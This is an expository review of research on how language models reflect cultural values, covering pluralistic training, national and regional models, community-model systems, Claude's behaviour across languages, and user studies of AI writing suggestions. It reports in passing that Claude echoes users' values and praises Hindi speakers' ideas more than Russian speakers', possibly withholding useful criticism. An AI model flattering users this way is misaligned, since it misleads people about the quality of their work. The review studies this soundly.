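Suppose RLHF would make a model call parental care a duty 90% of the time, and the target is 60%. To reach the target, each reply that takes this view becomes two thirds as likely, and each reply that takes another view becomes four times as likely. Within each view, well-written replies are still more likely than poorly written ones. In the experiments, training improved the reward on one subject and moved the shares of views on another closer to the target.

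### Training a model to present the range

For Overton pluralism, a single reply has to cover the reasonable views. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to do this without a special prompt. For each of thousands of social situations, they had a list of at least five perspectives. The model writes a list of its own followed by a summary, and receives a reward of roughly

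reward = 1.5 × coverage + 0.3 × uniqueness + a small bonus for format

Coverage is the share of the listed perspectives that appear in the reply. A program pairs each of the model's sentences with at most one listed perspective, so one vague sentence can't count for several. Uniqueness is the share of the model's perspectives that differ from one another. If the list has five perspectives on ageing parents, and the model gives three of them and repeats one, its coverage is 3/5 and its uniqueness is 3/4. During training, the model writes several replies to each prompt and learns to favour those that score above the average for that prompt.

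The uniqueness reward was necessary. Without it, the model's replies kept getting longer because it added near-repetitions to raise its coverage. But weighting uniqueness as heavily as coverage reduced coverage.

Training raised an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 21.0 to 47.2 on situations kept out of the training. The score measures how well replies express the listed perspectives. GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 when explicitly asked for several perspectives, and Modular Pluralism, a system that combines several community-specific models, also scored 39.2. On a separate benchmark of social and political questions, the trained Qwen scored 0.428, just behind GPT-5.4's 0.441, so the skill carried over to new kinds of question.

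A language model wrote most of the listed perspectives, and people reviewed them. A high score therefore means that the tested model covers the views on this list, which Fu and colleagues acknowledge may favour majority groups. If the list lacks a view common in rural Jordan, the tested model can leave that view out without lowering its score.

### Which kind of pluralism each method serves

| Training method | What it improves | Main cost or limit |
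|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on survey answers | Steerable pluralism, if a group's most common answer is enough | Answers become less varied within groups and between them |
| Fine-tuning on one country's majority values | Judgments that fit that majority | The model learns little about disagreement or about other countries |
| Training on one population's split | Distributional pluralism for that population | That population can become the default, and other skills may suffer |
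| Spectrum Tuning | Distributional pluralism, and steering by description or example | The model is a weaker assistant |
| Stance-distribution matching | Distributional pluralism with a chosen target | Someone has to set the target for each population |
| Reinforcement learning for coverage | Overton pluralism | The reply doesn't show how common each view is, and the list may omit some |

A company could try to combine some of these methods by training one model to list several views when a user asks for advice and to give single answers in the right proportions when a researcher asks for simulated respondents. The model would have to recognise which task it had been given. Sorensen and colleagues think that giving the best single reply and matching a distribution of answers may conflict so much that each needs its own model. In that case, the company would choose between the models, or combine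 their outputs, for each request.

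## Comparisons with models built for one country or region

Several governments, universities and local companies have built language models for their own people, known as *regional* or *sovereign* models. Most of those that researchers have tested don't match local values better than general-purpose models do, even though a model built for one population ought to. The way developers build them probably explains much of this.

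### What a regional model inherits

A developer who trains a model from scratch chooses all of its training text, but this is the most expensive method because the cost grows with both the size of the model and the amount of text. *Continued pretraining*, which trains a finished general model further on local text, is cheaper. Fine-tuning a general model on instructions in the local language usually costs even less, especially if the instructions are machine-translated from English.

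Continued pretraining and fine-tuning both start from the general model's parameters, so the values it learned remain wherever the new training doesn't change them. Fine-tuning on translated instructions does little to change them, because a sample reply written as if children leave home at 18 will read the same way in Hindi. Training from scratch avoids this, but the developer needs a huge amount of text and may take most of it from the web, as developers of general models do.

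A model built by a local company does not necessarily reflect local values. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared the default answers of eight models with the cultures of six countries. The answers of DeepSeek-V3.1, which a Chinese company built, were on average less than 15 points per cultural dimension from the United States. DeepSeek's models were more than 40 points per dimension from China, further than any of the others, and only OpenAI's GPT-4 showed any alignment with China.

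### Six Indian models against six general ones

*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) tested six of India's many regional models: Sarvam-M, Nanda, Krutrim-2, Airavata, Aryabhatta and Gajendra. It compared them with six general models, including GPT-4o and the models that four of the Indian ones were built from. Two of the tests covered values, using the ten map questions and 94 GlobalOpinionQA questions on which Indians and Americans differ. The other two covered practices, using 46 CulturalBench questions on Indian customs and 29 NormAd scenes of Indian etiquette.

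When no country was named, every Indian model was further from India on the map than the United States is. Telling the models to answer as an average Indian moved the general models about 20% closer to India, but the Indian models only 6%. Sarvam-M came closest of the six, but Mistral 3.1, the general model it is based on, was closer.

For the opinion questions, the researchers calculated which country a model leaned towards:

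lean = (similarity to India − similarity to the US) / (1 − similarity between India and the US)

Scores run from −1 (fully American) to 1 (fully Indian). Sarvam-M scored about −0.22, and no model leaned significantly towards India. When asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern their country, 53% of Indians and 17% of Americans said it would be very or somewhat good. Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98%. This badly misrepresents Indian opinion, though some developers would want an assistant to reject military rule.

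The table compares four Indian models with their parent models, using prompts that don't describe the respondent. Similarity runs from 0 to 1. Random guessing would score 25% on customs and 33% on etiquette.

| General model → Indian model | Similarity to Indian opinion | Similarity to American opinion | Indian customs (%) | Indian etiquette (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 → Gajendra | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.51 → 0.61 | 57 → 45 | 36 → 37 |
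| Llama 2 → Airavata | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.51 → 0.59 | 57 → 52 | 36 → 36 |
| Gemma → Aryabhatta | 0.23 → 0.59 | 0.34 → 0.57 | 50 → 53 | 48 → 38 |
| Mistral 3.1 → Sarvam-M | 0.33 → 0.44 | 0.43 → 0.55 | 81 → 79 | 61 → 35 |

Regional training mostly failed to improve models' knowledge of Indian practices and sometimes made it worse. In one example, a guest in India passes the salt with only her left hand, which many Indians consider disrespectful. Mistral 3.1 classified this as unacceptable, while Sarvam-M classified it as acceptable. GPT-4o scored 85% on Indian customs, higher than any of the six Indian models.

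The opinion scores are harder to interpret. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that an average American is a better stand-in for Indian values than any of the Indian models, but this is true only on the map. On the opinion questions, Indian and American answers had an average similarity of 0.48, and four of the six Indian models were closer to Indian opinion than that. All four models in the table were closer to Indian opinion than their parent models, but they were also closer to American opinion. This suggests that they had become less certain rather than more Indian, since a model that spreads its probability over all the options is moderately close to any group's answers. Gajendra and Airavata also scored close to chance on etiquette, which fits this explanation.

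The practice tests are small, with 46 questions on customs and 29 scenes on etiquette. The researchers repeated each question many times, but this doesn't add new questions. Sarvam-M's two-point fall on customs amounts to less than one question. Its 26-point fall on etiquette is harder to dismiss because it amounts to seven or eight scenes.

### What the Indian models suggested to writers

Agarwal and colleagues also asked 115 Indians to write about their favourite food, festival and public figure, and to write an email asking their boss for a holiday. Some wrote unaided. As they typed, the others received suggestions from GPT-4o, Sarvam-M, or Sarvam-M with an instruction that the user was Indian.

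The researchers then used software to measure how similar the assisted texts were in meaning to the unaided ones. The average similarity was 0.559 with GPT-4o and 0.575 with Sarvam-M, a small difference. For foods and public figures, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian, and included pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey. But for festivals it usually suggested Diwali, whereas GPT-4o suggested Christmas. When one participant chose Indian Independence Day, Sarvam-M suggested a barbecue, which is an American Fourth of July custom.

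With the instruction, all of the model's first suggestions were Indian, but the descriptions still read like a travel brochure written by an outsider, with "spices that tell a story". Average similarity hardly changed, at 0.578.

Agarwal and colleagues blame the training data. The developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra machine-translated English instructions and added little original Hindi text (about 6,000 WikiHow articles in one case). Translation can't fully explain the result, since Krutrim-2, which an Indian company seems to have trained from scratch, also leaned towards American opinion. Agarwal and colleagues didn't vary the data to test their explanation. The Indian models they studied are also small, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger sovereign models that Indian companies are now building.

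### Four Asian countries

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) is a newer comparison that includes stronger models. For its October 2026 data set, Re3Culture, more than 150 people in each of China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore filled in a questionnaire on ten basic values, such as security, tradition and self-direction. The researchers gave the same questionnaire to nine leading general models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and to five regional models (two Japanese, two Korean and one for Southeast Asia). They also fine-tuned 22 versions of the general model Qwen3.5-27B, each for one country, using one of six cultural data sets.

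All three kinds of model matched a country's people more closely on the questionnaire when asked to answer from that country's viewpoint, but none matched them as closely as a random selection of the participants did. That standard is rather generous to people, because the researchers compared each selection with the full sample they had drawn it from. A fresh sample of Koreans, for example, would match less well. But the models also had faults that this standard doesn't explain. They understated the variety within each country, and they matched adults under 45 better than older people. In Singapore, they matched Chinese, Malay and Indian residents better than smaller groups such as Eurasians.

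Nearly all the simulated profiles were also closer to what participants thought their community valued than to participants' own values. A regional model can therefore give a recognisable picture of Korean values that many Koreans don't personally share.

The researchers measured the distance between two groups as the average gap between their scores on the ten values, which come from answers on a scale from 0 to 5. The distance was 0.354 between countries and 0.306 between demographic groups within a country. Some of the distance within countries is probably due to chance, since a sample of 150 people contains few members of a small minority. Even so, a model that matched a country's average perfectly could be about as far from one of its groups as from a neighbouring country.

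A model that matched people's questionnaire answers perfectly might not give suitable advice either. Yao and colleagues had participants answer realistic questions and rank the values behind their answers. A person's questionnaire answers predicted which of two values they would rank higher only about 53% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction on law and social justice (0.201 to 0.153), but on personal life choices they gave self-direction about three times the weight of conformity (0.361 to 0.115).

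Local ratings collected for RLHF seem to carry little information about such priorities. Yao and colleagues examined 775 conversations about values or controversial subjects from PRISM, an existing collection of rated chats. Users mentioned agreement with their values as a reason for their preference in only 11.4% of these conversations, and helpfulness in 55.7%. Asking people directly which values matter in a situation would be more informative, and it isn't very expensive, at $15 to $28.50 per participant-hour including recruitment and management.

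### SEA-LION and Apertus

SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asia, is an example of how a regional project can gain from building on general models. *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of a team from Nanyang Technological University and AI Singapore, a programme at the National University of Singapore. *OpenSeal* (2026), a paper on a rival model, reports that the team built version 3.5 of SEA-LION from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. For version 4, the team trained one Gemma model further on about 500 billion tokens in 11 languages, including Khmer, Lao, Burmese and Tamil, and a Qwen model on about 100 billion tokens in seven languages.

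The newest version starts from Nemotron 3, by the American chipmaker Nvidia. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) reports that further training raised the larger model's overall score on SEA-HELM, a set of tests for the region's languages, from 49.30 to 63.44, and the smaller model's from 46.06 to 51.57. Someone who writes in Burmese may well notice these substantial gains in ability, but they don't show whether the model's values moved towards those of people in Myanmar. A team that changes the underlying model this often would also have to recheck values each time, since Llama, Qwen and Nemotron may express different values by default.

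Its version 4.5 was the Southeast Asian model in Re3Culture, which compared it with people in Singapore. Singapore is richer than most of the region and has an unusual ethnic mix, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well the model reflects people in Indonesia or Laos.

The Swiss technical universities EPFL and ETH Zurich trained Apertus from scratch on the Alps computer at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, with a grant from the centre. *Apertus* also thanks the telecoms company Swisscom and Lia Rumantscha, which promotes the Romansh language. Public institutions control the model, and outsiders can examine how they made it. But its developers took much of its training text from FineWeb-2, which any company can use, and designed the model for languages around the world. Its Swiss ownership is therefore not evidence that it has a Swiss outlook. To test for one, researchers would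 have to compare its answers with those of Swiss people, preferably in each of the country's languages.

### A general model with community models

Developers can also combine the two kinds of model. In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) connected a general model to several small *community models*, each fine-tuned on text from one group. Each community model writes a comment on a given question, and the general model then uses the comments in one of three ways, depending on the kind of pluralism wanted.

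For Overton pluralism, the general model summarises the community models' comments in one reply. These replies covered, on average, 68.5% more of the relevant values than the alternatives did. However, only about half of the comments were reflected at all in the final reply. The general model still filters what users see, so a community's views can be left out even when it has its own model.

For steerable pluralism, the general model picks the comment that best reflects a stated attribute, such as a religion or political party, and bases its reply on that comment. With this method, ChatGPT gave the most common answer of various American groups 56.4% of the time, up from 53.1%. The method depends on the general model recognising which comment is typical of the group, and it may not know this.

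For distributional pluralism, the general model works out a separate set of answer probabilities after reading each comment, and the system averages them:

d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ

Here dᵢ is the set of probabilities that follows from community i's comment, and wᵢ is the community's share of the population. Suppose the comment from a community with 30% of the population leads the general model to call parental care a duty 90% of the time, and the comment from a community with the other 70% leads it to do so 20% of the time. The combined figure is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 20% = 41%. With equal weights it would be 55%. Someone has to choose the weights and decide what counts as a community.

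The six original community models were trained on left-wing, centrist and right-wing text from news outlets and Reddit, mostly American. On GlobalOpinionQA, the method reduced the distance from people's answers by 25.8% for the United States but only 9.3% for Nigeria. Adding a model trained on descriptions of African culture reduced the distance for Nigeria and Kenya by a further 6.7% on average, and adding an Asian model reduced it for Japan and India by a further 5.2%. Neither addition increased the distance for unrelated countries.

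The method is attractive mainly because a developer can fill a gap without retraining the general model. The gains were modest, though, and one "Asian" model is a crude way to represent both Japan and India. The community models are all built from one Mistral model, so they may share its blind spots. The system must also run several models for each question. Feng and colleagues point out that a hateful group could add a model too.

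### One model or several

A national model built because general-purpose models underserve a country can itself underserve that country's minorities. The Sri Lankan models might do this, since they were trained on majority values and without any Tamil. In *Incorporating Diverse Perspectives in Cultural Alignment*, Wu, Chin and colleagues (2025) distinguish evaluations that focus on a culture's majority from those that account for its diversity. A national model could do very well on the first kind while serving minorities badly. Minorities may also find the model harder to avoid if schools and public offices adopt it.

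A country also does not need its own model to get answers specific to it, as the CultureSPA experiment showed with one model for 18 countries. The better argument for separate models is control. A public institution can decide what goes into its own model, open it to inspection and keep it running if a foreign company changes or withdraws its product. But users may have to accept a weaker model, as the Indian comparisons suggest.

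A set of national models also needs a rule for deciding which one answers. The language of the question won't always show which model to use. A rule based on location would send a Sri Lankan working in Singapore to the Singaporean model, even when she is asking about her mother's care in Sri Lanka. She could choose a model herself, but she would need to know how they differ.

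## Conversation records and studies with users

Most of the evidence so far comes from questions that researchers wrote. Chatbot users mostly ask for other things, such as an email draft or an opinion on a business plan. Records of their conversations show how a model behaves when nobody is testing it, and experiments with users can show whether the model changes what people do.

### The values Claude expresses in 20 languages

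Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) compares Claude's replies in the 20 languages people use most on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. Its method builds on *Values in the Wild* (2025), in which Huang, Durmus and colleagues had Claude models read conversations and name the values behind each reply. They defined a value as any consideration about what is good or important that seemed to influence the reply, and identified 3,307 values.

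For the new study, the researchers grouped these by hand into 339 broader labels. They then sampled 309,815 conversations in which the user's request was subjective, so Claude had to weigh trade-offs or use judgment. They split the sample evenly across three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 languages, with about 5,000 conversations for each pairing of model and language. Claude marked whether each label was present in each conversation.

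Many labels overlap. Replies labeled warm are often also labeled encouraging, and less often rigorous. The researchers used this overlap to condense the labels into four axes, much as Inglehart and Welzel condensed survey answers into two. A language's profile is the average position of all its conversations on these axes.

| Axis | Typical values at each end | Languages where Claude leaned furthest each way |
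|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Accommodation, respect for preferences / responsible guidance, harm reduction | Arabic / English |
| Warmth or rigour | Encouragement, positive framing / accuracy, transparency | Hindi and Arabic / English and Russian |
| Depth or brevity | Nuance, critical thinking / brevity, compliance | English / Arabic |
| Candour or execution | Honesty, intellectual humility / results, optimization | Dutch / Indonesian |

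Claude's responses differed most between languages in warmth and rigour, and in candour and execution. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude was more likely to joke, use polite language and praise the user's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. In Anthropic's example, two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might get different impressions of how good it is.

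### Why the controls matter

A simple comparison of languages could mislead, because people may use Claude for different things in different languages. Suppose 60% of Hindi conversations are about personal problems and 40% are about business, with the shares reversed in Russian, and that Claude is warm in 70% of personal conversations and 30% of business ones in both languages. Claude would then be warm in 54% of the Hindi conversations and 46% of the Russian ones, even though language has no effect on its warmth.

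The researchers therefore adjusted statistically for each conversation's task and topic. They also adjusted for the values the user expressed, because Claude tends to echo them. Huang and colleagues found, for instance, that when a user appeals to authenticity, Claude often stresses authenticity too.

These controls remove the obvious explanations, but they depend on what Claude could detect in the conversation. In the 2025 study, users stated no values explicitly in 55% of conversations. If Hindi speakers hint at a wish for encouragement that Russian speakers don't have, and Claude misses the hint, the adjustment can't remove its influence. The study compares conversations that are alike in many recorded respects, whereas the controlled language experiments compared identical requests.

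### What the four axes leave out

The four axes account for about 15% of the variation between conversations that remains after the controls, according to The Decoder's news report *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. Two languages could therefore match on all four axes and still differ in many of the values Claude expresses.

The axes also mostly describe the manner of a reply. Two warm replies in Hindi could have the same warmth score even if one told a woman to obey her parents and the other told her to take the job in Berlin. Values that bear directly on such a choice have little influence on the axes if Claude seldom expresses them. Filial piety, for example, was one of the rarer values in the 2025 study. These results don't contradict the finding that some recent models give nearly the same opinions in every language, because a model can give the same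 opinion more gently in Arabic.

The size of the differences is easier to judge for models than for languages. Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards deference by 0.14 standard deviations and Opus 4.7 towards caution by 0.24. If the positions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Sonnet conversation would be more deferential than a randomly chosen Opus one about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Few users would notice this in one conversation, but it could matter over millions of conversations.

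Another weakness is that Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models studied, assigned the labels. It might label ordinary Hindi courtesy as warmth, or miss a polite objection in Arabic. The Decoder reports that Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but could not rule out remaining bias. Outside researchers can't check the private conversations. The people in the sample are also unusual in their own countries, since they chose to use Claude and to use it in the language sampled, while many Indians who use it presumably write in English.

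Anthropic doesn't know what causes the differences. Training may produce the intended character more reliably in languages with plenty of data, or text in some languages may contain more professional writing. The company also doesn't know how much of the variation is desirable. Hindi speakers may expect a gentler tone from an adviser, in which case Claude is adapting well. They may also be getting less of the criticism that would improve their business plans. Researchers would have to ask Hindi speakers to find out, and the study did not compare Claude's replies with what anyone wanted.

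### Writing with American suggestions

Experiments can test whether a model's habits affect the people who use it. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans online, each of whom had lived in only one country. Each participant wrote three short essays on personal favourites and an email asking their boss for leave, all in English. The later test of the Indian model Sarvam-M used the same four tasks.

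Thirty-six of the Indians and 29 of the Americans were randomly assigned to receive suggestions from GPT-4o, which appeared in grey as they typed. They could accept a suggestion with one key or keep typing. The model was given the topic but not the writer's country. For food, its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and for festivals it was always Christmas.

The model's suggestions supplied 53% of the characters in Indians' finished essays, compared with 42% for Americans. They cut writing time by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that Americans benefited more, because Indians had to accept more suggestions to gain the same speed. That is a fair description of the effort involved, but not of the time saved.

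The average similarity in meaning between Indian and American essays on the same topic rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. A program that guessed the writer's country was right for 90.6% of the unaided essays and 83.5% of the assisted ones. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, only slightly better than the 55% that always guessing "Indian" would have achieved on the assisted emails.

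Some of this would happen with a model from any country, since texts will probably resemble one another when one program supplies about half of each. The researchers therefore also compared each country's assisted essays with the other country's unaided essays. Suggestions moved Indian writing towards unaided American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writing towards unaided Indian writing by 0.12. The difference is in the expected direction, but both shifts are small. The statistical tests also make the results look more certain than they are, because they treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent when only 118 people wrote the essays.

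Essays about Diwali show the change. An Indian who wrote unaided described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who had suggestions, wrote about family gatherings, gifts and a time of happiness and warmth. Nothing in the assisted essay is false, but much of it could also describe Christmas. Grammar correction doesn't seem to explain the convergence, because the suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups.

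There is less evidence that the suggestions changed what people chose to write about. Indian public figures appeared in 13 of 24 unaided Indian essays and 16 of 36 assisted ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Three of the 24 unaided writers chose Christmas, as did five of the 36 with suggestions. Most people seem to have ignored suggestions such as pizza and written about what they liked, though some of the wording came from the model.

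### Drafts that are too blunt or too apologetic

A preregistered experiment from September 2026 tested whether the influence runs only from West to East. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) studied 86 Japanese and 89 American full-time workers. Each wrote three emails in their own language to an imaginary supervisor, asking a favour, disagreeing or refusing a task. They wrote one email without help. For the other two, they could call up a complete AI draft and edit or ignore it.

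One draft was direct, which the researchers call *low-context* because the words carry the whole meaning. The other was *high-context*, with more hints, apologies and polite softening. In the request for leave at short notice, the writer of the low-context draft calls missing a friend's wedding "truly not an option", while the writer of the high-context draft apologises repeatedly and humbly asks for permission. The researchers scored each finished email by counting such markers of indirectness and politeness per 100 words.

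Without help, Japanese workers wrote in a more high-context style than Americans. When given drafts, both groups shifted towards the draft's style, and they shifted more when that style was foreign to them. Japanese workers shifted most with direct drafts, and Americans with apologetic ones. A Japanese model could therefore change Americans' writing as readily as an American model could change Japanese people's writing.

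A foreign style may have a stronger pull partly because it is further from the writer's own. Suppose a Japanese worker normally uses six markers per 100 words, a high-context draft has eight and a low-context draft has one, and her email always ends up halfway between her usual style and the draft's. The high-context draft then moves her by 1 and the low-context draft by 2.5, although she is equally open to both. The effect on her email is still real, but it doesn't show that people are more suggestible when a draft clashes with their culture.

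Sakai and colleagues also picked the drafts that differed most in style, to make an effect easier to detect, so ordinary drafts may differ less. When the team prompted GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in Japanese, all three wrote in a markedly more high-context style than in English. Recent models may therefore already adapt their style to a fair degree when people write in their own language. The Indian participants in the earlier experiment wrote in English, so the model did not have that clue.

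### Signs of convergence outside the laboratory

Both experiments lasted a single session. Published writing covers longer periods, but researchers can't control who uses AI. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) looked for traces of authors' native languages in the abstracts of research papers. The traces were weaker in abstracts written after language models arrived. They weakened further when the researchers had a model rewrite the abstracts, and this drop was larger than the difference between the two periods. The rewriting test gives an upper limit on AI's effect on published abstracts, since real authors don't all use AI and seldom have it rewrite everything.

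*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a large computing conference, summarises related work. Sourati and colleagues analysed 880,000 texts and found that language models leave the core content much the same but make the writing more uniform. Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model improved individual stories but also made them more alike. Each writer therefore has a good reason to accept a model's help, even though writing becomes less varied when everyone accepts it.

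Writers may welcome some of these changes. A Chinese chemist, for example, may be glad that reviewers can no longer tell that English is her second language. There is more reason for concern when people write about their own lives, as with Diwali, or when style conveys respect. The comparison over time also can't isolate the effect of language models, because translation software and the mix of people who publish may have changed.

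### Which replies people prefer

Developers could prevent such convergence more easily if they knew what users want. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recorded 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people born in 75 countries had with 21 models. Participants chose their own topics, though the researchers asked them to have some conversations about their values and some about issues that divide their community. Up to four models answered each conversation's opening message, and participants rated each answer on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect".

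Before they began, participants also rated how important various qualities are in a language model. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100. Reflecting the user's own values averaged only 54, and ratings varied widely. Consistent with this, Yao and colleagues later found that few PRISM participants gave agreement with their values as a reason for preferring a reply. Values may still matter to people, who may not notice them until a reply offends them.

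The models' ranking varied with where participants came from. One small model, Mistral-7B, ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, and a small Llama model ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. But random groups of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings, so some of the regional differences may be due to chance.

Within a country, no model came close to pleasing everyone. The most popular model for the American sample had a 45% chance of being someone's favourite when it appeared beside three others, compared with 25% if people had no preference. When Kirk and colleagues let a random group of 100 white participants pick one model for everybody, non-white participants tended to get a model they liked less than the one a representative group would have picked.

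PRISM has become a standard source for research on preferences, but its conversations date from late 2023 and are nearly all in English. Participants were online workers, more often white, Western and educated than the world's population. The models were told to keep their answers to 50 words, which left little room to explain several points of view.

### Five countries, and the disagreement inside them

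*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) used more representative samples. A team mostly at Meta surveyed 3,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 20 everyday requests, such as one for help talking to one's mother, participants picked the best of four replies in a local language. Three replies expressed different values, usually with one at each end of an axis of the Inglehart–Welzel map and one in between. The fourth was the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3.

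The researchers scored each person on each axis based on the values in the replies they chose. Scores varied widely within every country but differed little between the five countries. This is surprising because the axes come from questions that separate countries well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the countries scored similarly because the requests were everyday ones. For example, Brazilians and French people may disagree about the importance of God but want similar help with a wedding toast.

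They also had 21 models answer the requests and scored the replies the same way. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular, self-expressive quarter of the map, which contained only 41% of people's scores. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented replies than they did in English.

The contrast between varied people and uniform models is probably exaggerated. The main analysis left out every choice of the default reply, which Americans picked 61% of the time. About 14 of the 20 requests concerned the two map axes, so a typical American's score is based on two or three choices per axis. With so few, even people who chose at random would have widely scattered scores. Each model's score averages over many more requests, which reduces the chance variation. But chance can't explain why the models all lean the same way.

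The choices that the analysis left out are informative too.

| Country | Picked Llama's default reply (%) |
|---|---|
| United States | 61 |
| Italy | 53 |
| France | 51 |
| Brazil | 45 |
| India | 35 |

Picking at random among the four replies would give the default 25%, so it was popular everywhere, including in countries whose values it supposedly neglects. It was much more popular in the United States than in India, which fits the Western lean in the survey comparisons. But the team had asked for the other three replies to express particular values, which may have made them sound forced, and translation could have made the default less natural in Hindi.

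The same team then built Community Alignment, a public data set of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Training on diverse preferences depends on offering raters varied replies, because they can only choose among the replies they see. The team therefore asked a model to write several replies at once that represent diverse values. Four replies drawn separately from a model included a traditional one 15% of the time on average, compared with 60% when the model wrote all four together.

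### What people want AI to leave alone

Google researchers asked more directly about culture in *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (Van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2024 and January 2025, they surveyed 5,629 people in 13 countries. These were the United States, Mexico, Brazil, Italy, Germany, France, Nigeria, Cameroon, Japan, South Korea, Indonesia, India and the United Arab Emirates. Respondents chose the three parts of their identity that matter most to their culture, and said whether there are aspects of their culture that generative AI should never represent. The table shows six of the countries.

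| Country | Religion or tradition matters most (%) | Ethnicity or tribe matters most (%) | Some aspects off limits: yes (%) | No (%) | Not sure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 51 | 26 | 23 | 41 | 36 |
| United States | 40 | 33 | 32 | 35 | 33 |
| Nigeria | 60 | 70 | 34 | 45 | 22 |
| Indonesia | 68 | 74 | 35 | 43 | 22 |
| Italy | 32 | 12 | 41 | 32 | 28 |
| United Arab Emirates | 55 | 30 | 42 | 33 | 25 |

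People in different countries mean different things by culture. Ethnicity was among the top three aspects of culture for 74% of Indonesians and 12% of Italians. A model that adapts only to nationality would miss what many people care about, since 48% of all respondents chose religion or tradition and 36% chose nationality.

Respondents in every country were divided over what, if anything, AI should leave alone. Those who wanted limits named subjects such as prayers, sacred rituals and historical traumas. Respondents also considered inaccurate results more harmful than no result, which suggests that a model should indicate its uncertainty about, for example, a Nigerian ritual. Van Liemt and colleagues propose adjusting how often a model refuses according to the user's location. In the Emirates, this would satisfy the 42% of respondents who want some subjects off limits but frustrate the 33%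 who don't.

The survey measures opinions about AI in general, including pictures, and 32% of respondents had little or no familiarity with the technology. Small differences between countries mean little because the samples were limited. Cameroon had only 56 respondents, the Nigerian respondents were all under 35, and people in India and Nigeria had to answer in English.

### From what a model expresses to what it does to people

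A model's distance from Jordan on the values map comes largely from questions about God, abortion and authority, but PRISM participants who could choose freely tended to talk about recipes, travel and popular culture. The five-country survey suggests that national differences shrink for requests of that kind. However, everyday requests are a poor test of less common conversations, such as one about a daughter's quarrel with her parents over a job abroad, where a model's values may do the most harm.

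Conversation records cover both kinds, but they don't show what happens after the reply. Anthropic can tell from them that Claude praised Hindi speakers' ideas more often, but not whether those users then trusted it too much or started worse businesses. The company proposes interviewing users about their trust, wellbeing and decisions, and relating the answers to the values Claude expressed. That would help, but people who want reassurance may both prompt a warmer reply and judge it more kindly. It would be more convincing to give some randomly chosen Hindi speakers a version of Claude as rigorous as the English one, then compare their decisions with those of other Hindi speakers some months later.

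Because the writing experiments assigned help at random, they can show that suggestions changed the texts, but not how long the change lasts. People who were paid two dollars for four short essays had little reason to add the goddess back to an essay about Diwali. Someone who uses the same assistant every day might learn to overrule it, or might come to write the way it suggests even without its help. The emails also had no real recipients. The Japanese workers wrote to an imaginary supervisor, so the experiment couldn't test whether a real one would have taken offence.
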